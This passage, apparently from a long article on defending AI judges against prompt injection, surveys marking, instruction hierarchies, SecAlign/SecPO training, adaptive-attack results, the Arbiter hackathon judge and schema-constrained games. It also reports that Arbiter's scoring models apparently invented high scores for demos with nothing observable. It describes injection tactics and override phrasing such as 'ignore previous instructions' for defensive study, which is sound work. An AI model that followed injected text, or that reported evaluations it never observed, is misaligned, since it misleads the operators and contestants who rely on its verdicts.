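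Datamarking replaces every space in the player's text with a chosen character. This marks the text throughout, so there is no closing marker for the player to forge. Base64 is a standard way of rewriting data using 64 plain characters, and an instruction encoded in it does not look like an instruction until the model decodes it.

The Microsoft researchers reported that spotlighting cut the attack success rate from over 50% to under 2% on the GPT models of the time, with little loss in task performance. That result is no longer good evidence of how well marking works, because the models are old and the attacks were not adapted to the marking. David C still counts marking among the techniques that make injection harder, and mentions that even enclosing outside text in XML tags, as in the delimiting example, can help.

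Heavy marking causes more problems for a judge than for a program that summarises web pages. A grader that scores style or punctuation needs the essay as the student typed it. Encoding makes the text a third longer, and the model has to decode it correctly, so a weaker model may misread the plan it is scoring. Marking also doesn't protect the judge from false claims, such as the claim that the door was never locked.

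### Ranking the sources

A mark works only if it changes how the model treats the marked text, and model developers now train for that. In April 2024 OpenAI researchers proposed an "instruction hierarchy", in which a model follows the higher-ranked source when two sources conflict. They trained GPT-3.5 on examples of such conflicts and reported that its robustness rose by up to 63% on their tests, and that it also rose against some kinds of attack left out of the training.

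OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists the sources that a current model has to rank: safety policies in system messages, developer guidance, user requests and information found online. Online information usually arrives in a tool message, which carries the output of tools such as web search and has the lowest rank. The article introduced IH-Challenge, a set of training examples for this ranking. Training GPT-5-Mini on it raised the model's average score over 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%.

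Player text doesn't fit neatly into this order, because it comes from a user but the developer wants the model to treat it as data. If the plan goes in a user message, the player's requests still have a user's authority wherever the developer has given no instruction. This is the right behaviour for an assistant, because a user may reasonably ask for an answer in French. But if the referee's rules don't cover unusually inventive plans, a player who suggests judging them generously is making a request that no higher-ranked instruction forbids.

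Putting the plan inside the developer's message is worse because it gives the player's words the developer's rank. The judging prompt published in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* has this layout. The developer could instead present the plan as the output of a tool. This is slightly fictional, since no tool fetched the plan, but it gives the text the lowest rank and fits the text's purpose.

A ranking also settles only conflicts between instructions. The claim about the unlocked door conflicts with no instruction at all.

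### A separate channel: StruQ and SecAlign

StruQ, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in early 2024, came closest to the parameterised query that Willison had hoped for. It gives the model separate channels for the trusted prompt and untrusted data, divided by reserved markers. The researchers trained the model on examples in which the data channel contained an instruction and the correct response ignored it. Hand-written attacks almost stopped working, but text optimised against the model by a program often still succeeded. SecAlign, published by an overlapping team in October 2024, brought success rates under 10%, even for attacks more sophisticated than those used in training.

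*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta-SecAlign, the successor to SecAlign, uses a message role to mark data. The trusted prompt goes in a "user" message, and the untrusted data goes in a message with a new role called "input". As with any role, typed text cannot forge the real markers, but it can imitate a boundary, so training has to make the model disregard the imitation.

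The training examples need no human labels:

1. The researchers take an ordinary example with an instruction and some data, such as "Correct the spelling" and a paragraph.
2. They take the instruction from a second example, perhaps "Name three rivers", and put it at the beginning or end of the paragraph. This makes the injected input.
3. The original model answers the first example without the added text. Its corrected paragraph becomes the good answer.
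4. The original model answers the second example alone. Its list of rivers becomes the bad answer.

StruQ trained the model only to produce good answers. SecAlign also trains it away from bad ones, using a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Write x for the injected input, p for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and p₀ for the probability that the original model gave to it. For each pair of answers, DPO computes

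`margin = β × ( log[p(good | x) / p₀(good | x)] − log[p(bad | x) / p₀(bad | x)] )`

`loss = −log σ(margin)`

where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss. It does so by making the good answer likelier than it was for the original model and the bad answer less likely. At the start the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. By the time the margin reaches 5, the loss is below 0.01 and there is little left to gain. The constant β, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how far the model has to move before that happens.

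Training could teach a model to ignore injected instructions by making it bad at following any instruction. Comparing everything with the original model discourages this kind of damage.

### Detectors and deny-lists

A developer who rents a model from a company usually cannot retrain it this way, but may try to catch attacks before they reach it. The crudest filter is a deny-list, which is a set of phrases that the program refuses. David C advises against it because there are infinitely many ways to rephrase an attack. Any version missing from the list gets past the filter.

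Deny-lists also catch legitimate input. In the cellar game, a player might plan to shout to the guard to ignore his previous instructions, which is a good plan but contains the best-known attack phrase. Matching words without regard to meaning also causes errors in security research. One standard test of injection defences counts an attack as successful if a certain word appears in the model's output. Chen and colleagues read 1,024 outputs themselves and found that this rule had wrongly counted 67 as successes, often because the word was part of a longer one, as "cat" is part of "indicate".

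A trained detector handles rephrasing better, because it can recognise an instruction in wording it has never seen. But it is another model reading untrusted text, so an attacker can target it too, as Maloyan and Namiot found with their classifier. Perplexity filters work best against the unreadable strings that some automated attacks produce, and work poorly against fluent sentences. Splitting the judging between two models has different weaknesses.

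### "The Attacker Moves Second"

The chief objection to all of these methods comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. They tested 12 published defences, including spotlighting, StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and several detectors on the market, against adaptive attackers. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the papers that proposed them had mostly reported success rates near zero.

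The earlier figures accurately measured how a new defence performed against old attacks. But anyone attacking a product in use chooses the attack after the developer has chosen the defence.

Chen and colleagues' tests show that the older practice of measuring a defense only against fixed attacks can make it look much more effective than it is. They trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, with the Meta-SecAlign method and tested it on AgentDojo, a set of office-like tasks in which planted text is meant to make an agent call a harmful tool. Training cut the success rate of the benchmark's fixed attacks from 26.9% to 2.2%. Against an adaptive attack from *The Attacker Moves Second*, with up to 800 attempts at each of 80 cases, it cut the rate only from 81.3% (65 cases) to 78.8% (63 cases).

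The objection concerns persistent attackers who make many attempts, so it does not predict what happens when a bored player makes a single attempt. It also covers only the defences that existed at the time, and some researchers have since trained models against the attacks that broke them.

### SecPO: training against stronger attacks

Chen and colleagues published SecPO in October 2026. One of them, Chawin Sitawarin, had also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*. They identify two faults in Meta-SecAlign, one in the loss and one in the training examples.

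The DPO loss is flawed because it compares the new model with the original model's behaviour on the injected input. The original model obeys the injection, so the comparison keeps the new model close to the behaviour that training should remove.

Chen and colleagues imagine an ideal model that meets two conditions. Given an injected input, it behaves as if the injection were absent. Given a clean input, it behaves like the original model. It follows that the ideal model, given an injected input, behaves exactly as the original model does on the clean version:

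`p_ideal(answer | injected) = p₀(answer | clean)`

Nobody has the ideal model, but the researchers can compute the right-hand side during training. They made each injected input by adding text to a clean one, so they can run the original model on the clean one. SecPO differs from DPO only in replacing p₀(… | x), wherever it appears in the formula, with the original model's probability for the same answer given the clean input.

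An example with invented numbers shows how DPO and SecPO differ. Suppose that, given an injected input, the original model assigns a log-probability of −60 to the good answer and −20 to the bad one, so the gap (good minus bad) is −40. Given the clean input, the log-probabilities are −20 and −70, so the gap is 50. With β at 0.1, when the gap for the model in training reaches 10 on the injected input, the DPO margin is 0.1 × (10 + 40), or 5, and training on that example nearly stops. At the same point, the SecPO margin is 0.1 × (10 − 50), or −4. The SecPO loss is still about 4, and it stays noticeable until the gap approaches 100.

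A preference of 10 makes the good answer about 22,000 times as likely as the bad one, but it leaves little room for a stronger attack, since the injection in this example moved the original model's preference by 90. On a small Llama model trained on identical data, DPO lowered the average log-probability of the bad answers to about −400, and SecPO to about −700.

Meta-SecAlign's other fault was that it trained on weak, fixed injections. For SecPO, an attacking model wrote new injections for each training example, and a judge model scored their effect on the current version of the defended model. The training used the most effective of 240 attempts. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end GPUs for an 8-billion-parameter model. Reusing the finished set of 19,157 examples to train Qwen3.6-27B took 7 hours on eight GPUs.

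| Attack on Qwen3.6-27B | Original model | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, on text tasks | 98.9% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Adaptive search, on text tasks, up to 800 attempts | 100.0% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Specially trained attacker, on text tasks, 10 attempts | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| Fixed, on AgentDojo | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive search, on AgentDojo, up to 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

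In rows with several attempts, the percentage is the share of cases in which at least one attempt worked. The defended model did about as well as the original on ordinary work, averaging 89.1% on six tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, compared with 88.9% for the original. Across three adaptive attacks, training on the stronger examples divided the success rate by 1.5 to 14.5, and adding the new loss divided it by a further 2.4 to 4.6.

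This defence is a real answer to *The Attacker Moves Second*, because it withstood most attempts at an attack that beat its predecessor in nearly every case. The attack succeeded in 8.8% of cases, but that is only 7 out of 80, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 17%. The researchers also chose the attacks themselves, although they kept those methods out of the training. Earlier defences also looked good in their own papers, and outside attackers have had only weeks to study this one.

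### Whether this training would protect a judge

Chen and colleagues exclude malicious users from their scope and assume an honest user whose assistant reads hostile documents. A judged game can still fit the template, because the template's roles need not match the people involved. The developer writes the rules of the game in the "user" message, and the program puts the player's plan in the "input" message. The plan is then in the same place as a stranger's email would be when an assistant has to read it.

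Most of the training examples also differ from a player's attack because the injected task is unrelated to the real one, such as a task about rivers in a spelling exercise. A player wants the model to do its assigned task but reach a different result. The closest evidence comes from 481 cases in which the injected request was close to the real task. In one, the model had to diagnose a patient, and the injected text asked for a plausible wrong diagnosis. Such requests succeeded in 12.3% of cases with SecPO, 55.1% with Meta-SecAlign and 58.8% with the original model. An instruction to award a high score is a request of this type, so SecPO would probably reduce such attacks considerably but not end them.

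The method does not cover false claims, because its training needs a clean version of every input, meaning the text without the injection. Removing the claim about the unlocked door from the player's plan leaves no plan. The ideal model's behaviour on that plan is therefore undefined, and the training does not teach the model to question what the player says.

### What companies report for their own models

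OpenAI now trains its commercial models in a broadly similar way. The Hacker News (2026) describes GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI trains alongside a varied group of defending models. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a sixth as many failures on a test of direct injection as GPT-5.5, released four months earlier, and credited GPT-Red with the improvement.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, reports separate results for direct and indirect attacks, as well as results on attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the result for direct attacks on the previous model. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) gives figures for GPT-6 Sol, Astra's sibling model.

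| Model | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Gray Swan: success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0.05% | 3.77% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% | 8.5% |

Direct injection is the closest match to a player's attack, and the failure rate of one in 10,000 is far below the 30% that Maloyan and Namiot measured for plain orders on Claude-3-Opus. But OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to test it, so the test probably resembles the training. People outside OpenAI wrote the Gray Swan attacks, but they did so in early 2026, before Astra's release, so the attacks weren't adapted to it. None of these tests involved scoring text.

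A model's score depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score on an older set of attacks hidden in the output of connected services. It failed 3.77% of the time on the newer tests, and Gray Swan's attacks succeeded in 27% of scenarios. OpenAI has since retired the older set because recent models all do so well on it.

The figures also don't show whether a player's text is safer in a user message or a tool message. GPT-6 Sol failed far less often on direct attacks than on indirect ones, but the two tests used different attacks with different aims, so the difference may not come from the message type. A developer would have to try the same player text in both positions to find out.

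Anthropic's results also depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that one attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts when the model was writing code. When the model was operating a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards switched on. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one in 200 would almost certainly succeed. The attacker therefore succeeded quickly in some scenarios and failed all 200 times in others.

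Later Claude models did better. Digital Applied (2026) quotes a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic said in June that Fable 5's sister model, Mythos 5, had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark.

A newer model may be less resistant to attack than the one before it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI found the November models less resistant to jailbreaks (attempts to make a model do something it should refuse) and adjusted them in response. Jailbreaks are different from prompt injection, but the episode is a reason to repeat any injection test when a supplier changes the model.

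### When each attempt costs something

An attack success rate of 0.01% does not guarantee safety, and *The Attacker Moves Second* gives reason to expect a higher rate when attackers persist. A low rate can still protect a system if each attempt takes a lot of effort or money.

In Freysa, one message in 482 won about $47,000, so a message was worth about $98 on average. If one message in 10,000 had won, the average would have been less than $5, below even the $10 fee for the first message.

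Most games charge nothing for an attempt. If a script submits 1,000 plans, and each has an independent one in 10,000 chance of success, the script succeeds at least once about 10% of the time. If the chance is 0.21%, Astra's rate for indirect attacks, the script succeeds at least once about 88% of the time. The developer can limit attempts without charging for them, for instance by allowing one per day. An attacker with a single account and a one in 10,000 chance would then wait 27 years on average to succeed, though someone who can open new accounts freely would wait much less.

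Developers also get more warning when attacks rarely succeed, because a hundred strange plans from one account are easier to spot than a single plan that works the first time. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, and recommends logging enough of the model's input and output to notice the early failures.

These sums hold only if every attacker starts from nothing, but players share what they find. Once a Reddit user had described the bracket trick in Where Winds Meet, other players could copy it without any failed attempts of their own. If the same wording keeps working, only the first player has to search for it.

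## Arbiter: a hackathon judge split into two models (2026)

Training can make a model more resistant to injected text, but the model that gives the verdict still has to read that text. A developer can instead have one model take in what the contestant supplies and other models give the verdict. Arbiter, an AI judge for hackathons (events where teams build software within a time limit and then demonstrate it), works roughly this way.

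Nebula:Fog held a hackathon on AI and cybersecurity in San Francisco on 14 March 2026, with 100 places and more than $5,000 in prizes. The schedule gave each team three minutes for a demo and two for questions. Arbiter had already scored 15 demos from the 2025 event, and Nebula:Fog advertised the live event with the line "Come build something it can't roast." According to Starlog's summary of the project, *Building an Adversarially Hardened AI Judge with Dual-LLM Privilege Separation*, the organisers also expected contestants to try to break the judge.

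### Willison's two models

Willison (2023) proposed the idea in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, for an assistant that reads its owner's email. A privileged model takes requests from the owner and can use tools, for example to send or delete messages. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material and has no tools, and the design assumes that an attacker may take control of it at any moment. A controller written in ordinary code passes data between the two models.

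Suppose the owner asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model outputs a command to fetch the email, and the controller runs it and stores the email as $VAR1. The privileged model then outputs a command to summarize $VAR1. The controller puts the email into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the reply as $VAR2. The privileged model then outputs a command to display $VAR2, and the controller runs it. The owner reads the summary, but the privileged model has received only the names $VAR1 and $VAR2.

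As an exception, Willison lets the quarantined model pass on a category, such as "invoice" or "newsletter", if code has checked that its reply is one of a fixed set. Any other text from that model could carry an injection. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad", partly because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would waste all the effort.

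A judge cannot follow this pattern completely. An assistant can display a summary without reading it, but a judge given only the name $VAR1 would have nothing to score. Arbiter therefore passes written notes from the first model to the others.

### One demo, from camera to commentary

Arbiter's home page and the project's own security review, Arbiter's *Prompt Injection Security Assessment* (2026), describe what happens during a demo:

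1. Google's Gemini Live service receives the audio and video. It produces a transcript of the speech and short observations about what is happening.
2. Code searches this material for injections with 11 text patterns, and a separate program looks for suspicious text in the video image. The code deletes any note that matches a pattern.
3. Three models score the remaining notes independently. They are Gemini, Claude and a model hosted by the company Groq.
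4. Code combines the three sets of scores, checks for outliers and calculates a total.
5. A model hosted by Groq writes a commentary, and a speech program reads it to the audience in a British accent. Another model call handles questions and answers.

The calculation in step 4 is easy to check from outside. All 23 totals that Nebula:Fog published fit the same formula, to within rounding:

`total = 0.4 × technical execution + 0.3 × innovation + 0.3 × demo quality + 0.1 × bonus`

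Genomics, the third-place team, scored 7.0, 7.9 and 6.5, with a bonus score of 7.9. The formula gives 7.91, and the published total is 7.9. A contestant who influenced a model could change the scores that go into the formula but not its weights.

Step 2 keeps only raw sound and pictures away from the scoring models, not all raw input as the security review says. The published reasons for the scores quote what presenters said and what was on their screens. Genomics demonstrated an injection hidden in genetic data files, and the reasons for its score quote the output of the model that had followed the injected instructions. Contestants' words therefore reached the scoring models whenever no pattern matched them. Under Willison's rule, none of this text should have reached those models.

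### How a joke undid the separation

Arbiter was supposed to mock anyone who tried to manipulate it. When the code detected an injection, it kept the text away from the scoring models but copied the first 200 characters into the prompts for the commentary and the questions. The commentary model was instructed to include a joke about the attempt, so it had to read and respond to the attack. The review rates both the copying and the instruction as critical faults. A separate prompt for generating jokes also contained the raw text.

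Detecting an attack therefore sent it to the commentary model, which was privileged, so a better detector would have sent that model more attacks.

The fault's high rating is defensible even though it did not let an attacker reach the scoring models. Arbiter delivered its commentary, which included a technical assessment of the project, aloud to a room full of people. A contestant who could influence the commentary might have got public praise or embarrassed the organisers without changing any scores.

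The joke does not require the attacker's words. By the time the commentary model runs, the code has already registered that someone attempted an injection and whether it was in speech or on screen. The review recommends sending only a short description of those facts, or a joke written in advance, and estimates that the change would take two hours. The commentary would then fall within Willison's exception, because the code would choose the message from a fixed set.

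It is less clear what the developers fixed. The review covers version 1.0.0 and lists nine faults with recommendations, but no repairs. Starlog reports that version 1.1.0 fixed 11 findings, which does not match the review's count. Arbiter's home page mentions a classifier and injection detection in seven languages. Neither appears in the review, so the developers may have added them later, but better detection alone would not fix the leak.

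Two of the smaller faults affected ordinary contestants. The code cleaned team names before scoring but not before commentary, so a team could put formatting into the commentary prompt through its name. The patterns also matched innocent remarks, such as a presenter explaining that "from now on" users can monitor their systems. The code then deleted the whole note, so the team lost credit for anything else in it.

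### When the notes are false

A contestant can influence the notes without giving any instruction. Suppose a presenter says that a tool found 40 security holes when it found none. The first model may accurately write that the presenter reported 40 security holes. No pattern will match the note, and the scoring models cannot inspect the tool. If the first model shortens the note to "the tool found 40 security holes", the note no longer shows that the number came from the presenter.

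In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a related weakness in the original pattern. In an example Willison quotes from their paper, an assistant must send a client a document, and the quarantined model extracts the document's name and the client's address from a file. The file's contents can't change the privileged model's plan, but an attacker who controls the file can still supply the wrong address.

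Access to the evidence can greatly reduce a model judge's errors. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a panel of models that judged scientific claims without seeing the research behind them. The panel accepted 44 of 190 claims that it should have rejected, 21 of them unanimously. Checking each accepted claim against the full abstract of the relevant paper reduced the 44 errors to two.

Devfolio's *How we built an AI hackathon judge* describes a system built to examine more than a team's presentation and to check, among other things, which of the team's claims the code supports. That should catch many false descriptions, but contestants also write the code, and a comment in it can contain an injection. Giving the judge more evidence may therefore also expose it to more untrusted text. If a claim is testable, ordinary code can avoid this trade-off by running the team's tool on an example with a known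 answer.

### High scores with nothing to observe

The hackathon's results suggest that the scoring models could make mistakes even without being given a false claim. AgentRange and DoYouKnowWhatYouBuiltLastSummer tied for first with 8.3 out of 10. The reasons given for their scores describe teams of AI agents carrying out attacks in a live demo and praise the structure of AgentRange's code. But Arbiter's closing comparison of all the teams, published by Nebula:Fog, refers to "the complete absence of observable content" for both.

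Both teams also scored 7.9 for technical execution, 7.0 for innovation and 7.5 for demo quality. Most likely, the scoring models received no useful notes and made up a demo that suited the event. The notes may instead have existed during scoring and disappeared before the comparison. The security review found that, under one condition, the defence code ran on an empty set of observations without giving a warning, which may or may not be related.

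TeamKickass got 6.3, also with no observable content, according to the comparison. The reasons given for the score were the length of the demo and a record of zero detected injection attempts. That zero was apparently Arbiter's count of attacks on itself, but the scoring output cited it as a sign that the team's own injection detector had failed. The closing comparison cited the same number as evidence of AgentRange's security awareness.

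Teams scored much lower when the notes recorded a failure. MagicThing's notes described a blank video feed and unintelligible speech for 201 seconds, and it got 1.4. Many other teams had blank feeds too, and it is unclear whether the video was also blank for the audience or only for Arbiter. A team with a working demo could have lost points because of a broken connection to the judge. A code check for a minimum number of usable notes before scoring would have sent both the empty records and the broken feeds to a person.

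Nebula:Fog did not report how many injections were attempted or whether any succeeded, so the event provides no attack success rate for Arbiter. The strange scores are not evidence of an attack. It is unclear whether the prizes followed Arbiter's ranking.

### Three judges with the same weakness

Using three scoring models and letting the majority decide helps if the models make different mistakes. If each model gives a worthless demo a winning score with probability q, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3q² − 2q³. *Augur* (2026), a paper on simulating reactions to new products and policies, gives the same formula for correct votes. If each model is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time.

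Now suppose that 15% of worthless demos fool every judge, perhaps because they contain a plausible false claim. To keep each judge's overall error rate at 20%, let each one err independently on about 5.9% of the rest. The panel then does much less good:

| How the judges err | One judge | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 20% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Together on 15% of demos, otherwise independently | 20% | 15.8% | 15.0% |
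| Always together | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Real panels seem to have many errors in common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

`effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)`

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The measured φ was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 votes and three to about 1.7. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to less than 2.6 votes.

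The panel answered 72.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 71.8% for its best member. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened in about 0.02% of cases. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors, with a correlation of 0.603, even though they come from different companies. Arbiter also used a Claude and a Gemini model, though not necessarily these versions.

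*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise found that judges from different model families do not make independent errors if they share a prompt. Neither experiment involved attacks, and people disagree on many of Kohli's questions. The results may still be a better guide to how mixed judges handle false claims than Maloyan and Namiot's finding that mixed committees resist injections, because an attack tuned to one model may fail on another, while a believable lie in plain English does not need to be tuned to any model.

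Arbiter's three scoring models also all read the same notes, so choosing different models wouldn't fix an error in the notes. If Gemini transcribes a presenter's words incorrectly or records a false claim as a fact, the error reaches all three. A second observer could catch some of the transcription errors, but it would receive the same false claim from the presenter.

Outlier handling can increase the effect of an attack. Starlog reports that Arbiter gives less weight to a score if its distance from the median is large compared with the median distance of all the scores. If the three scores are 5, 6 and 10, the median is 6 and the distances are 1, 0 and 4. The median distance is 1, so the 10 counts for less. But if an attack raises two of the scores to 10 and the third is 5, the median is 10 and the unaffected 5 becomes the outlier. Arbiter's dashboard lets an operator override each stage,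 so it could also show the three scores and let the operator decide before the audience sees a total.

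## IF:CARGO and Latent Space: games in which the model only translates

Arbiter needed models to score the demos because no program could apply a rulebook to them. Many games have rules that code can apply, so their developers can limit the model to translation and leave every outcome to the engine, the part of the program that applies the rules and keeps track of the game. Two research prototypes work this way. In IF:CARGO players program robots in ordinary language, and in Latent Space they invent spells.

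Both games handle a player's sentence in three steps:

1. The model turns the sentence into an entry in a closed schema, which is a fixed list of fields and permitted values.
2. Ordinary code checks the entry and discards it if it does not fit.
3. The engine carries out the entry under fixed rules, and the result determines whether the player succeeds.

The schema has no field where the model could mark the game as won. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls the general design an "action selector" and compares it to a switch statement, which picks one branch of a program from a fixed list.

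### Rules for robots

IF:CARGO is a puzzle game on a grid, in which robots move forward until a rule changes what they do. The player types a condition in one box and a response in another, and the model combines them into a rule. Each rule has a condition, an action, a target robot or chip, and optional parameters such as a direction, a number of steps, an object's state or a wait (Hsu, Zhang and colleagues, *IF:CARGO*, 2026).

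Suppose a player writes that a robot meeting a wall should turn left and go two squares. The entry would list the wall as the condition, a move as the action, "left" as the direction and 2 as the number of steps. The engine checks that the game has mechanics for each of these, so a rule that makes the robot fly would fail in a game without flying robots. If the rule passes, the engine applies it whenever the robot meets a wall. If two rules conflict, the one with higher priority wins. A claim that the level is already finished has no effect, because the engine works out what the robot has done and uses rules only as instructions for the robot.

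Hsu and colleagues tested the game on 24 people, who each played eight levels and rated how predictable and controllable the robots were on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the averages for three of the levels:

| Level | Thinking time | Attempts | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a simple reaction | 104 seconds | 1.42 | 4.50 |
| 5: several robots | 99 seconds | 1.04 | 4.67 |
| 6: several robots | 480 seconds | 4.04 | 3.42 |

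The paper lists coordinating several robots among the harder mechanics, but level 5 needed the fewest attempts of all eight levels. The particular puzzle probably mattered more than the number of robots.

Afterwards, 16 of the 24 players described the model as a translation intermediary. Five saw it as a collaborator and three as a tool for carrying out instructions. When a robot did something unexpected, 14 players checked the logic of their own instructions and eight reconsidered the route. Players of Freysa and Where Winds Meet had good reason to try to manipulate the model instead, because its judgment determined the result. But the IF:CARGO players had no prize to win, so the test shows little about what a determined cheat would try.

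The model is not supposed to solve the puzzles. A schema cannot ensure this, since a rule the model worked out looks the same as one the player worked out. Leaving the level's map out of the prompt would be a better safeguard, because the model does not need the map to translate.

### From a sentence to a spell

Latent Space has a battle mode in which players take turns attacking each other with spells they have described. Drake and Dong (2025), in *Real-Time World Crafting*, print one example: "A controllable wind pixie that warps me when I call". The corresponding entry is in JSON, a common text format for structured data. It is called "Wind scout" and consists of four components, the first of which is

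`{componentType: "projectile", radius: 2, speed: 15, gravity: 0}`

| Component | Settings | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Projectile | radius 2, speed 15, gravity 0 | An object flies without falling |
| Element | wind | The spell counts as wind magic |
| Controllable | mana cost 0.1 | The player can steer it, using up mana, the game's magical energy |
| Button trigger | contains "teleport caster" | Pressing a button teleports the player |

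The entry does not mention a pixie. The closest available equivalent was a projectile that the player can steer.

Before the spell takes effect, code removes any stray text around the JSON and checks its syntax. It then confirms that every component type exists and every number is within its permitted range. If the model had omitted the projectile's speed, the code would have filled in a default value. If the entry had been unusable, the spell would have ended in a harmless "fizzle", which shows the player that it failed and keeps the game from crashing. The prompt also instructs the model to use only the listed options, but the code enforces this even when the model doesn't follow the prompt.

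The engine then creates an object and attaches the four components to it as data. Separate code handles each kind of behaviour, such as moving every object that has projectile data. None of this code reads the player's sentence, so describing the pixie as unstoppable would not let it pass through a wall.

### What the validity rates measure

Drake and Dong tested four models with six prompting methods each. Depending on the combination, 96% to 100% of the spells were valid. The game also has a sandbox mode, in which players describe materials and the model writes rules for how they behave. Validity rates in that mode ranged from 76% to 100%. If each combination handled 50 descriptions of each kind, as the totals imply, 4 of 1,200 spells failed, compared with 48 of 1,200 materials.

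These figures include entries that the code had repaired. They also do not measure whether a valid spell was the one the player wanted. Gemma 3, the smallest model, produced valid spells almost every time, but a model judge rated its spells significantly lower than those of the larger models.

Other tests have found the same gap between valid and correct output. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, had 21 models extract information into a fixed format. The models nearly always followed the format, but even the best got only 83.0% of the values exactly right when extracting from ordinary text. Under this strict measure, "United States" is wrong if the expected value is "American". *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that forcing the model Qwen3-8B to follow a schema increased the share of well-formed function calls by 15.5 percentage points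 but the share of correct ones by only 5.5.

In a game, a wrong but valid entry can frustrate an honest player, who may not know whether the plan or the translation failed. Hsu and colleagues suggest showing players the compiled rule, which would let them tell which it was.

### The player's words as a proposal

Clerc, Lourdeaux and colleagues (2026), in *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM*, give a formal version of this design. The state of the world, w, is a set of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (hunter, is at, forest). An operation is a possible change to the world. It has a set of preconditions (Pre), a set of facts that it adds (Add) and a set that it deletes (Del). The program may apply it only if all its preconditions are in w:

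`Pre ⊆ w`

The new state is then

`w′ = (w \ Del) ∪ Add`

which means the old facts without the deleted ones, plus the added ones.

The researchers used a version of *Little Red Riding Hood* in which the player is the hunter. An operation for entering the cottage might require the hunter to be at the door and the door to be unlocked. It would delete the fact that the hunter is at the door and add the fact that the hunter is inside. If the player types "I go in", the model matches the words to this operation, and code checks the two preconditions. If the door is locked, the game state stays the same.

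Typing that the wolf is already dead does not make it true, because only an operation can add a fact. In the paper's words, the input is "only a proposal expressed by the player". The bracketed claims that worked in Where Winds Meet would therefore fail here, as long as the list of operations is fixed.

In Clerc and colleagues' own system, if no operation on the list matches the player's command, a model writes a new one, including its preconditions and effects, and the program adds it. The code still checks the preconditions, but the model may have made them very easy to meet. A player's claim can then become a fact in the game because the model wrote an operation to fit it. Clerc and colleagues acknowledge that this gives players a lot of freedom but leads to an "unbounded expansion of the narrative space". They tested three versions of the system for 100 sessions each, with another model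 playing the hunter, so the results are not evidence about human players who try to cheat.

*Orchestrated Reality* (Huang, Li and Fang, 2026) also lets a model propose changes to the game state, but checks more than their format. Code applies a change only if the change fits the schema, the character responsible has permission to make it, and the game's rules allow it. In the paper's example, the player walks into a tavern and the model proposes a new value for the player's position. The value fits the schema, players may change their own position, and entering a public tavern requires no skill check, so the code applies the change.

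A proposal to give the player 1,000 coins could pass the format check because 1,000 is a valid number. Only a rule about where coins come from would stop it, and Huang and colleagues admit that their rules cannot cover everything. Their code does not check the model's narration, and in one session of 24 turns, a character's missing finger moved from one hand to the other. The narration could similarly describe players finding a sword that was never added to their inventory, but they would not be able to fight with it.

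### Fields that contain a ruling

A closed schema offers much less protection if one of its fields contains the decision itself. In *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models as referees for a tabletop role-playing game. Each model had to state whether an action required a dice roll, name the relevant skill and give a short reason. The field for the roll accepted only true or false.

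Other models wrote the players' statements, describing each action in several ways, and people checked them. On average, the referees ruled incorrectly on 3.63% of plain statements. The error rate rose to 9.58% when players claimed expertise and to 17.05% when they gave a plausible but irrelevant reason, for example that a wall's rough bricks make it easy to climb. GPT-5.4 ruled incorrectly on 43.14% of the statements with such a reason.

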